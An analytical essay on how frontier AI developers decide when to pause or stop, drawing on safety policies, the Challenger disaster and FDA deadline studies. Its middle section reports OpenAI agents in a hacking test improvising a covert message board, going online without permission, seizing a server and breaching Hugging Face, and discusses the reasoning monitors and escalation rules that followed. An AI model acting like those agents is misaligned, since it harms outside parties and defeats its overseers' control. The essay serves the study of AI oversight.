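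Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, which also defines a highly capable model. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Under the new wording, a steady rate of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of a rapid acceleration, whereas a steady trend might just continue. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

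The appendix became much more relevant in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported on a securities filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

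Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and meeting the threshold doesn't by itself trigger a delay under the appendix. Neither promise to delay applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Outsiders would have trouble checking this, since they would need to know what several companies expect from their unreleased models.

### How other developers treat a careless rival

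Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards in an area where another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

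Suppose OpenAI requires a filter that blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 60 percent. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival would still let OpenAI lower its own standard to 61 percent. The clause's main protection is therefore its condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether its plan meets that condition. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer, and left open whether the company would adopt its own protocols if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

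OpenAI's clause lets a careless rival lower the standard but doesn't raise it when a rival is more careful. Anthropic's appendix at least requires some effort when a competitor does better. Neither company promises to stop merely because a competitor has.

### Would stopping alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's argument depends on how much one developer can change the total risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if every developer continues, 9 percent if one stops and 2 percent if all of them stop. A developer might reasonably decide that reducing the risk by one percentage point isn't worth losing its business and influence, even if it would gladly stop along with the others. If its work also makes other companies' models safer, stopping alone could raise the risk above 10 percent.

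This is a serious argument, and it is how a single optimizer would reason. But every developer can make it at the same time, including one that greatly exaggerates how careful it is. The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If rivals already sell models that help people make biological weapons, one more such model may add little risk. But other companies' carelessness doesn't make a developer's own AI less likely to sabotage its research.

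Critics also objected to how Anthropic changed its position. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz argued that the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection holds even if the new policy is wiser. A promise to pause is useful to employees and governments partly because they can plan around it, and they will trust the company's next promise less if it withdraws this one before keeping it requires a sacrifice.

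Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks rivals can pull standards up as well as down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this "race to the top" works in hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

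There is some evidence that a developer's safety practices influence its rivals. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic caused these changes, because governments were also pushing for such measures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Amodei's evidence about hiring is his own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

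Amodei accepts that although a company in the lead can do more to raise its rivals' standards, it also speeds up the whole field. He maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. One example, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), is that it held back its Mythos model for four months. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but objects that at other times it doesn't. He also considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. If he is right, encouraging rivals to match them while also encouraging them to build more powerful models is a poor trade. Because Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent when a company is behind, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead.

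Another difficulty is that the formula for social aspirations seems to give the safest developer no reason to improve. Suppose three developers score 60, 60 and 90 on some measure of safety. Each of the weaker ones has rivals that average 75, so it is 15 points short and has a reason to improve. The best one has rivals that average 60, so it is 30 points ahead, and the comparison doesn't encourage it to improve or even to stay at 90. For the race to the top to work, at least one developer needs a safety standard that doesn't depend on its rivals.

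### Separate safety targets

A developer could set itself safety targets with their own measures and deadlines. If it treats missing one as a failure in its own right, the theory predicts that it will start looking for a remedy even when sales are good and competitors are careless. Without such targets, it may start looking only after an accident or when a safety problem threatens a launch.

Anthropic has set some targets of this kind. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop an internal method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Because the standard was the skill of outside attackers, a careless competitor couldn't lower it. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.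 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties the company had run between April and September.

The theory expects a firm to stop searching once it reaches a target. Anthropic removed the goal from its list on October 19. Its policy requires it to replace goals it achieves, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer goal, to produce a policy framework on how quickly AI development should proceed. The company has also promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it, which directly guards against a falling aspiration level.

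However, Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, and missing one wouldn't automatically delay a model. A developer that misses its safety and revenue targets in the same month still has to decide which to deal with first, like the less profitable airlines after a crash. A safety target would constrain that choice more if the developer specified in advance which launch it would postpone if it missed the target, and who could overrule the delay.

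## How do standing procedures decide what happens when a warning appears?

A missed safety target delays a launch only if somebody measures the result, recognizes it as a failure and tells a person who can delay the launch. A developer's standard operating procedures settle most of this in advance. They determine what a leader knows when making a choice and what happens if the leader does nothing.

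Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks. Someone must first decide which versions to test, including whether to test those that customers will never use. A score of 58 percent means little until a rule specifies which scores are alarming. If the result goes into a weekly summary, the head of security may not read it until Friday, whereas an automatic page would wake an engineer the same night. That engineer may have the authority to stop work on the model, or may have to persuade the researchers in charge of it. The procedure also determines whether work continues or stops if nobody answers the page.

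### Continue or stop by default

Some procedures let work continue unless someone objects, and others stop it unless someone approves. Both lead to the same result when people understand the warning, but when people are unsure, busy or asleep, work continues under the first kind and stops under the second.

Suppose a developer's monitors raise 100 alerts in a month, and 5 of them are real dangers. Staff dismiss 59 harmless alerts and recognize one real danger, which leaves 40 alerts they can't judge, 4 of them real. If work continues by default, 4 dangerous runs carry on. If it stops by default, the developer interrupts 36 harmless runs to stop those 4. Stopping is the better default if a dangerous run does more than nine times as much harm as interrupting a harmless one.

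A single optimizer would make this calculation and change the default whenever the numbers changed. Cyert and March's firm would be more likely to keep a default set when its models could do less damage. It would also hear more about needless stops than about missed dangers, because a team will complain when its run is stopped for no good reason, while a missed danger goes unnoticed until it causes harm.

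Stopping by default does not guarantee safety, because people can get used to approving requests. A committee that has approved fifty similar requests without trouble will probably not examine the next one closely.

### From evaluation to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model that reaches the more dangerous "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different departments reviews the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's top leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

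At Anthropic, the main document is the Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from the company's models and whether their benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so what counts as an alarm depends heavily on judgment. The policy also suggests that a developer could write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. Whoever decides whether a new model fits an existing category would then largely determine whether it gets a new analysis.

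Google DeepMind updated its policy in April 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. This makes stopping the default until the body approves the safety case. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk called the update an improvement overall, but found its new section on governance thin and noted that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgment.

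These documents describe who advises and who decides, but they don't record past decisions. Outsiders can't learn from them how often OpenAI's advisory group has opposed a release, how often leaders have overruled it, or how long reviewers get to read the evidence. Outsiders also can't easily tell how an engineer's puzzling observation would reach any of these committees.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

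The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in unusually cold weather, letting hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

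In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that the rules had led them to accept a dangerous design. She had expected to find misconduct of the kind often blamed for the disaster, in which managers under pressure to keep to the schedule knowingly risked the crew's lives.

The designers had expected no damage to the rings. When a shuttle came back with an eroded ring in 1981, engineers calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint. They also believed that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, so they classified the erosion as an acceptable risk and reported it through the normal review before the next flight. They now expected damage of that size. When worse damage appeared, they analyzed it the same way and again found reasons to accept it.

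Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It is also organizational learning as Levitt and March describe it, because each safe return made NASA more likely to reuse the reasoning behind the launch.

In 1985, after especially serious damage, NASA imposed a formal constraint that blocked launches unless an official waived it. The waiver became a routine step, and the official responsible granted it before every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

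The same habits weakened the engineers' case on the final evening. NASA expected arguments backed by numbers, and the numbers on temperature were ambiguous. The worst leak of hot gas past a ring had happened on the coldest launch, but a ring had also leaked on a warm one. Some Thiokol staff later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

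Vaughan argues that the schedule influenced what people regarded as normal long before the last evening, so nobody had to weigh the crew's lives against a delay. This is hard to prove from documents and interviews, because people who talk themselves into a convenient belief leave much the same records as people who reach it honestly. But NASA did something similar again. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found that a piece of foam had fatally damaged its wing during launch, and that the agency had come to accept such foam strikes.

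If Vaughan is right, punishing reckless managers would not have prevented the accident. A damage limit that nobody could raise during flight preparations might have helped, and so might a reviewer who saw the whole series of damaged rings at once.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks on their own. During the test, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Agents running an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. In an August technical report, OpenAI described what its staff had seen before the attack.

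In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on one of the company's servers, and also saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

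A week later, the agents' heavy activity crashed the server. Responders opened a security incident on July 5 and found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the server. The tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But agents were on the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

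Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. After another internal alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff investigated the agents more closely, and on July 20 they connected them to the break-in. The company stopped the tests and disclosed its involvement on July 21. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since the first sighting in May, and more than three weeks since the on-call staff let the test continue.

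Even then, stopping took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, but later found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

Responders knew about the message board on June 27. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

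Some likely reasons follow from the behavioral theory, though OpenAI has not confirmed them. A test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking, so a responder who traces an alert to such a test may think the test explains it. The warnings also looked like different kinds of problem. The team in May saw a model behaving strangely, while the responders in July had a broken server to repair. OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Similarly, Air Force planners in the Cuban missile crisis prepared for the wrong problem because of the label "mobile".

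The July repair resembles problemistic search. Staff fixed the fault that had caused the visible damage and restarted the tests once the server worked again. If they had asked why the agents were trying to communicate, they might have expected the agents to find another way to do it.

Normalization of deviance fits OpenAI's case less well. NASA's engineers analyzed damaged O-rings for years and repeatedly approved them in formal reviews. OpenAI's known warnings occurred over about eight weeks, and different groups of staff may have seen them. The closest thing to a formal acceptance was the on-call staff's advice on June 27.

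### What the investigations could establish

OpenAI's report gives a detailed chronology but, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, it contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. He concluded that staff who saw the message board had decided not to interfere and not to tell their superiors. His conclusion goes further than OpenAI's account, which says only that a team saw the activity and that the leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the board. The team might have stayed silent or told someone who did nothing.

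An outside investigation also left this question open. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The seven questions agreed for the investigation were about the models and the test, not the staff. OpenAI limited the period to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the sighting in May and the company's response after July 19. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

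The researchers also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident, and they caught it making mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

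In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI for inviting independent researchers but objected that the company had decided who investigated and what they saw. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to have much more access, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Interviews would matter most for finding out why a warning led to no action.

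### A failed routine, weak incentives or a technical error?

Technical errors explain how the agents got out, but they don't explain why a test continued after people had traced an alarm to it, or why the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board. The agents exploited flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, in an environment it had tested. Some security experts thought the attack should have been easy to stop because it was loud and used old techniques, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

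Gaps in monitoring were partly technical and partly organizational. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had used this software mainly on coding agents and many training runs and did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This comparison is probably too favorable, because OpenAI has since improved the system using what it learned from the incident. An alert also doesn't stop a test by itself, as the decision on June 27 shows.

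Weak incentives to stop the test are harder to rule out. Stopping a test delays researchers' work, and a person who stops it for a false alarm may look foolish. If the on-call staff understood the danger but let the test continue for these reasons, a clearer procedure would help only if it also changed those incentives. The restart on July 7, a day after the repairs, is consistent with pressure to keep working.

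On the other hand, staff took the server offline the day they discovered how badly it was compromised, which suggests they were willing to interrupt work when they recognized a serious problem. OpenAI's much larger response after July 20, including training pauses, is weaker evidence of that willingness, because by then another company had been attacked and the public was about to find out.

OpenAI also has a motive to blame poor communication, which sounds better than staff ignoring a danger they understood. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by late August. Incentives can also work through routines. A company that cares more about its products than its internal tests may monitor the products first, so the on-call engineer could miss a warning without ever choosing between safety and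 speed.

A failed routine is therefore the best available explanation for the delay, but not for the whole incident. This explanation would be weaker if records showed that the on-call staff had understood the threat to other companies on June 27, and stronger if they had followed a written procedure that treated anything inside a hacking test as harmless.

### OpenAI's new default

OpenAI's remedies include stronger security, changes to how it trains models, and several changes to procedure. The company now requires its reasoning monitors on all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also writing rules on which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

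It also now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If such a rule had applied on June 27, and the system had classified the alert as that severe, the on-call staff would have had to show that the activity was harmless to let it continue.

The rule still depended on someone responding. In August, OpenAI was still working on a way to shut down tests automatically, so a test could continue if nobody answered. OpenAI also aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If notification and response both took the full time allowed, the agents would have an hour before the pause. OpenAI's long-term goal is for severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

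### Outside evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a different change, which was to place outside evaluators inside each frontier developer, with continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026 and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers.

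Such evaluators could change who hears about a warning. An evaluator with access to both the June incident reports and the May notes might have connected them without waiting for either team to pass them on. An outsider might also be less used to behavior that staff had come to see as normal. However, the duties Amodei lists don't include the power to stop a run. Unless a company adds that power, its own staff still decide whether work continues.

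The precedent Amodei cites is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. These supervisors have a mixed record. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

There is little public evidence on how embedded evaluators work at an AI developer. METR's visits to OpenAI are the closest detailed example, but they took place after the incident and covered an agreed set of questions. The visits suggest that time on site matters, because the researchers planned to stay for two days and substantially revised their understanding after OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that worry about discouraging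 companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgment while drafting and editing the report, although it stood by its conclusions. An embedded evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill would have the same worry every day.

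## How do release schedules and training runs affect when a developer can stop?

A person with the power to stop a model can use it more easily at some points in the developer's cadence (the regular timing of its training runs, tests and releases) than at others. Stopping a month before a training run begins may only mean rearranging a plan, while stopping the day before a launch may mean breaking promises to customers. If a warning comes at an awkward point in the cycle, people may agree that it is serious and still put off acting on it.

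### Change by the calendar

Problemistic search starts when something goes wrong. Firms also change course because a set date has arrived, which researchers call time pacing. Connie Gersick described both patterns in a 1994 study of one venture-backed start-up. As *Event and outcome driven explanations of entrepreneurship* (2017) recounts, Gersick interviewed the company's leaders and investors every month and observed board meetings. The leaders sometimes acted when the right event occurred and sometimes reconsidered their strategy because they had reached a milestone date. An AI developer that reviews its safeguards every six months uses time pacing, while one that reviews them after an accident responds to events.

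Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, found that the most successful of the computer firms they studied, all given pseudonyms, used time pacing. Midas replaced its main product every 24 months, and Titan started new projects every 18. Staff knew in advance who would begin work on the next product and when everyone else would join. The firms with the weakest products had no such rhythm. At one of them, Saturn, two projects had gone on for 15 years, and managers said they had no formal way to stop them.

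Midas once departed from its release schedule to add a product in response to a competitor. The extra work delayed the main product and confused the sales staff, and sales of the main product suffered. Managers vowed never to disrupt the schedule again. Another firm, Wanderer, stopped a project in late March and tried to restart it in mid-May. By then, some of the team had moved to other work, and their replacements had a lot to learn.

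Brown and Eisenhardt argue that regular intervals help a firm drop outdated plans, because everyone knows when the next chance to reconsider will come. They also describe "a relentless sense of urgency" that keeps people on schedule. One might infer that AI developers will mostly stop between one model and the next, and that managers will resist interrupting a cycle already under way. The evidence comes from a handful of firms in the 1990s, and their success may have made regular schedules possible rather than resulted from them.

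A developer acting as a single optimizer might also stop between models, because stopping then costs less. It would be clearer evidence for the behavioral theory if a developer learned something alarming halfway through a cycle and left the decision to the next scheduled review, even though waiting saved nothing.

### What a stop costs at each stage

A developer first plans a model and reserves the computing power to train it. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive computation, the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Staff test it, start using it themselves, and then release it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that projects will take longer from start to deployment as developers use more computing power, so a company must commit to its largest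 models furthest in advance.

Developers keep most of the relevant figures confidential. The costs and decision-makers below are inferences from what happens at each stage.

| Stage | Main cost of a stop | Who would probably have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A later finish, and fees for reserved machines if nobody else can use them | Executives and research leaders |
| Pretraining | Delay to every later stage, and idle or reassigned machines | Research leaders, and the chief executive for a long pause |
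| Later training | Delay and some repeated work, though the pretrained model remains | The heads of several training teams |
| Testing | A later launch | Whoever approves the release, under pressure from product staff |
| Internal use | Researchers lose their most capable tool | The research leaders who depend on it |
| Release | Lost revenue and broken promises to customers | The chief executive, with sales staff and business partners objecting |
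| After release | Customers' own products stop working | The chief executive, lawyers and the largest customers |

When deciding whether to stop, a company should ignore sunk costs, the money it has already spent and can't get back, because that money is gone either way. Only future costs and benefits should count. Even so, a developer that reasons this way will find it harder to abandon a model in the middle of a run than before the run starts.

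Suppose a training run costs $500 million and the finished model should earn $600 million. Before the run, going ahead is worth $100 million, so an optimizer cancels it if the expected harm is greater than that. After the developer has spent $300 million, finishing costs only another $200 million. Going ahead is now worth $400 million, so the expected harm has to be four times as large to justify abandoning the model. Once training is complete, the figure is close to $600 million. The threshold rises even though the optimizer ignores sunk costs, because there is less left to spend.

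People often find sunk costs hard to ignore, which makes stopping harder still. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between parts of a company. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money than students who had inherited someone else's choice. An executive who approved a training run may be in the same position as the first group if the run produces worrying results.

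A developer loses much less by pausing a training run than by abandoning it, because engineers regularly save the model's state and can resume from there. They already do this often. Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, 419 of them unplanned and mostly due to faulty hardware. A developer that can recover from a hardware failure can usually also pause for a safety review, at least technically. The larger problems are the later finish and the disruption to everyone who had planned around the old date, as at Wanderer.

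How much a delay hurts a developer depends on its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was postponing a pretraining run that had not begun, which is less disruptive than stopping one under way.

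Before a training run, developers can't test the new model, so they have to use earlier models and forecasts to judge how dangerous it might be. By the time they can test it, stopping is more expensive, and more people have reasons to object. Developers could partly avoid this problem by scheduling reviews during the run and arranging other work for the machines in case a review leads to a pause.

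### Less time for testing

Developers publish little about how long their current training runs last. The Llama figures cover most of two months, and the Chinese company DeepSeek said it pretrained its V3 model in less than two months in 2024. Both models are old for the field, so they give only a rough idea of today's runs.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks later, and GPT-5.2 four weeks after that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 eleven weeks after Opus 4, and Opus 4.5 sixteen weeks after Opus 4.1. Releases can come more often than pretraining runs because a developer can produce an update by doing more post-training on an existing model.

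Short intervals between models leave less time for testing. If a developer trains a new model every three months and tests each one for six, it will have finished training the next two by the time it releases the first, so customers will always get a model two generations old. Unless the tests become faster, the developer may cut testing time to reduce this lag, even though no one has decided that the models need less testing.

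In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also described the tests as less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts testing time at six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

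The numbers alone don't show that the tests got worse. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, whereas a small update may need less testing, and automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. But some dangers take time to find. Testers need to learn how a model behaves before they can bring out its full abilities, and if they find a problem on the last day, nobody has time to fix it and test again.

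Outsiders had even less time that spring, because Google DeepMind did not publish a safety report on its flagship model until weeks after releasing it. The first version of the report had few details, as Obsolete noted.

Later changes, such as Google DeepMind's safety cases and Anthropic's outside evaluators, cover what a company must show or who may review its work. They don't guarantee testers a set number of days, so a developer could follow all of them and still rush the testing.

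### Drug approvals before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, provides evidence on whether deadlines make safety decisions worse. In 1992, Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to decide on 90 percent of applications within six months for urgent drugs and twelve months for others. In 1997, Congress cut the twelve months to ten. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

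Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn used these deadlines in a study published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Fourteen percent of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The figure for the other drugs was 3 percent.

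The FDA disputed these results, saying it could not reproduce the study's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, argued that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the study's "near a deadline" group should have contained most of the drugs.

Carpenter corrected the figures that summer. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch" too. The new rates were 15 percent of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change the result considerably.

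A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), first examined when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs since 1950. Once urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve those still under review in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals did not cluster this way before the deadlines existed.

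For drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the researchers compared approvals in the last two months before a deadline with all others. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The comparison adjusted for the disease, how new the treatment was, and the company's experience.

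Drugs with doubtful evidence may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline even if nobody hurries. To address this, the researchers also compared these drugs with ones that had taken about as long to approve before the deadlines existed, and reported similar results. They suggest that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff should be settling the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks.

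Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the larger study still contained errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so both sides were defending earlier positions. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes only "a potential link".

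Other research makes the link more plausible. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no law requires it. Drugs approved at those times had significantly more harmful effects, including deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most. The researchers think regulators hurry to meet internal targets. This study is closer to an AI developer's situation, because a developer also sets most of its own dates.

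The comparison with AI is still loose. Unlike the FDA, which judges other companies' products and earns nothing from their sales, a developer judges its own model and profits from releasing it, so it could be more tempted to hurry. But a developer can move a date it chose itself, and it can change a model after release more easily than a drug company can change a pill. Nobody has yet measured whether AI models released close to a planned date cause more harm.

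The explanation that Carpenter and colleagues propose applies to AI companies better than their numbers do. Everybody notices a missed deadline at once and the penalty is certain, while harm from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and may take years to appear. A launch date has the same advantage over a safety test. Deadlines can still be worthwhile, since patients also suffer when a good drug comes late, but someone has to compare the benefit of speed with the mistakes it causes.

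### Waiting periods

A developer can also slow itself down by scheduling a delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic said in November 2026 it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the waiting period an experiment and said it might become longer.

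He also proposed a law requiring such a wait from every frontier developer, at first for "perhaps 60 to 90 days". A government agency could then extend it substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors, who had been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market for only a few weeks. A more charitable explanation is that a law would hold back all of Anthropic's American rivals equally, while a voluntary wait holds back only Anthropic.

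How much a waiting period restricts research depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finishes one every T days and has to wait W days before using it, its researchers work with the previous model for this share of the time:

W / T (as long as W is no greater than T)

If a new model arrives every 90 days, a 14-day wait before researchers can use it keeps them on the older model 16 percent of the time, and a 60-day wait does so 67 percent of the time. If progress speeds up and models arrive every 45 days, the 14-day wait keeps researchers on the older model 31 percent of the time, and the 60-day wait means they never use the newest one. A fixed wait therefore restricts research more as progress gets faster, without anyone having to notice the acceleration and call for a stop.

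Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are median results from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty, and the longer estimate generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

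In the same model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the postponement, which is partly why a developer gives up little by stopping before a run.

Lifland welcomes the waiting periods and thinks 14 days is useful practice, but considers even 90 days far too short. The group would prefer to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

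The wait may also restrict Anthropic less than the formula suggests. If researchers already have to wait 10 days while a new model is tested, the rule adds only 4 more. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, so it could treat a series of small improvements as routine. Different kinds of research also overlap, because a model that helps safety researchers find errors in their code may speed up work on the next model too.

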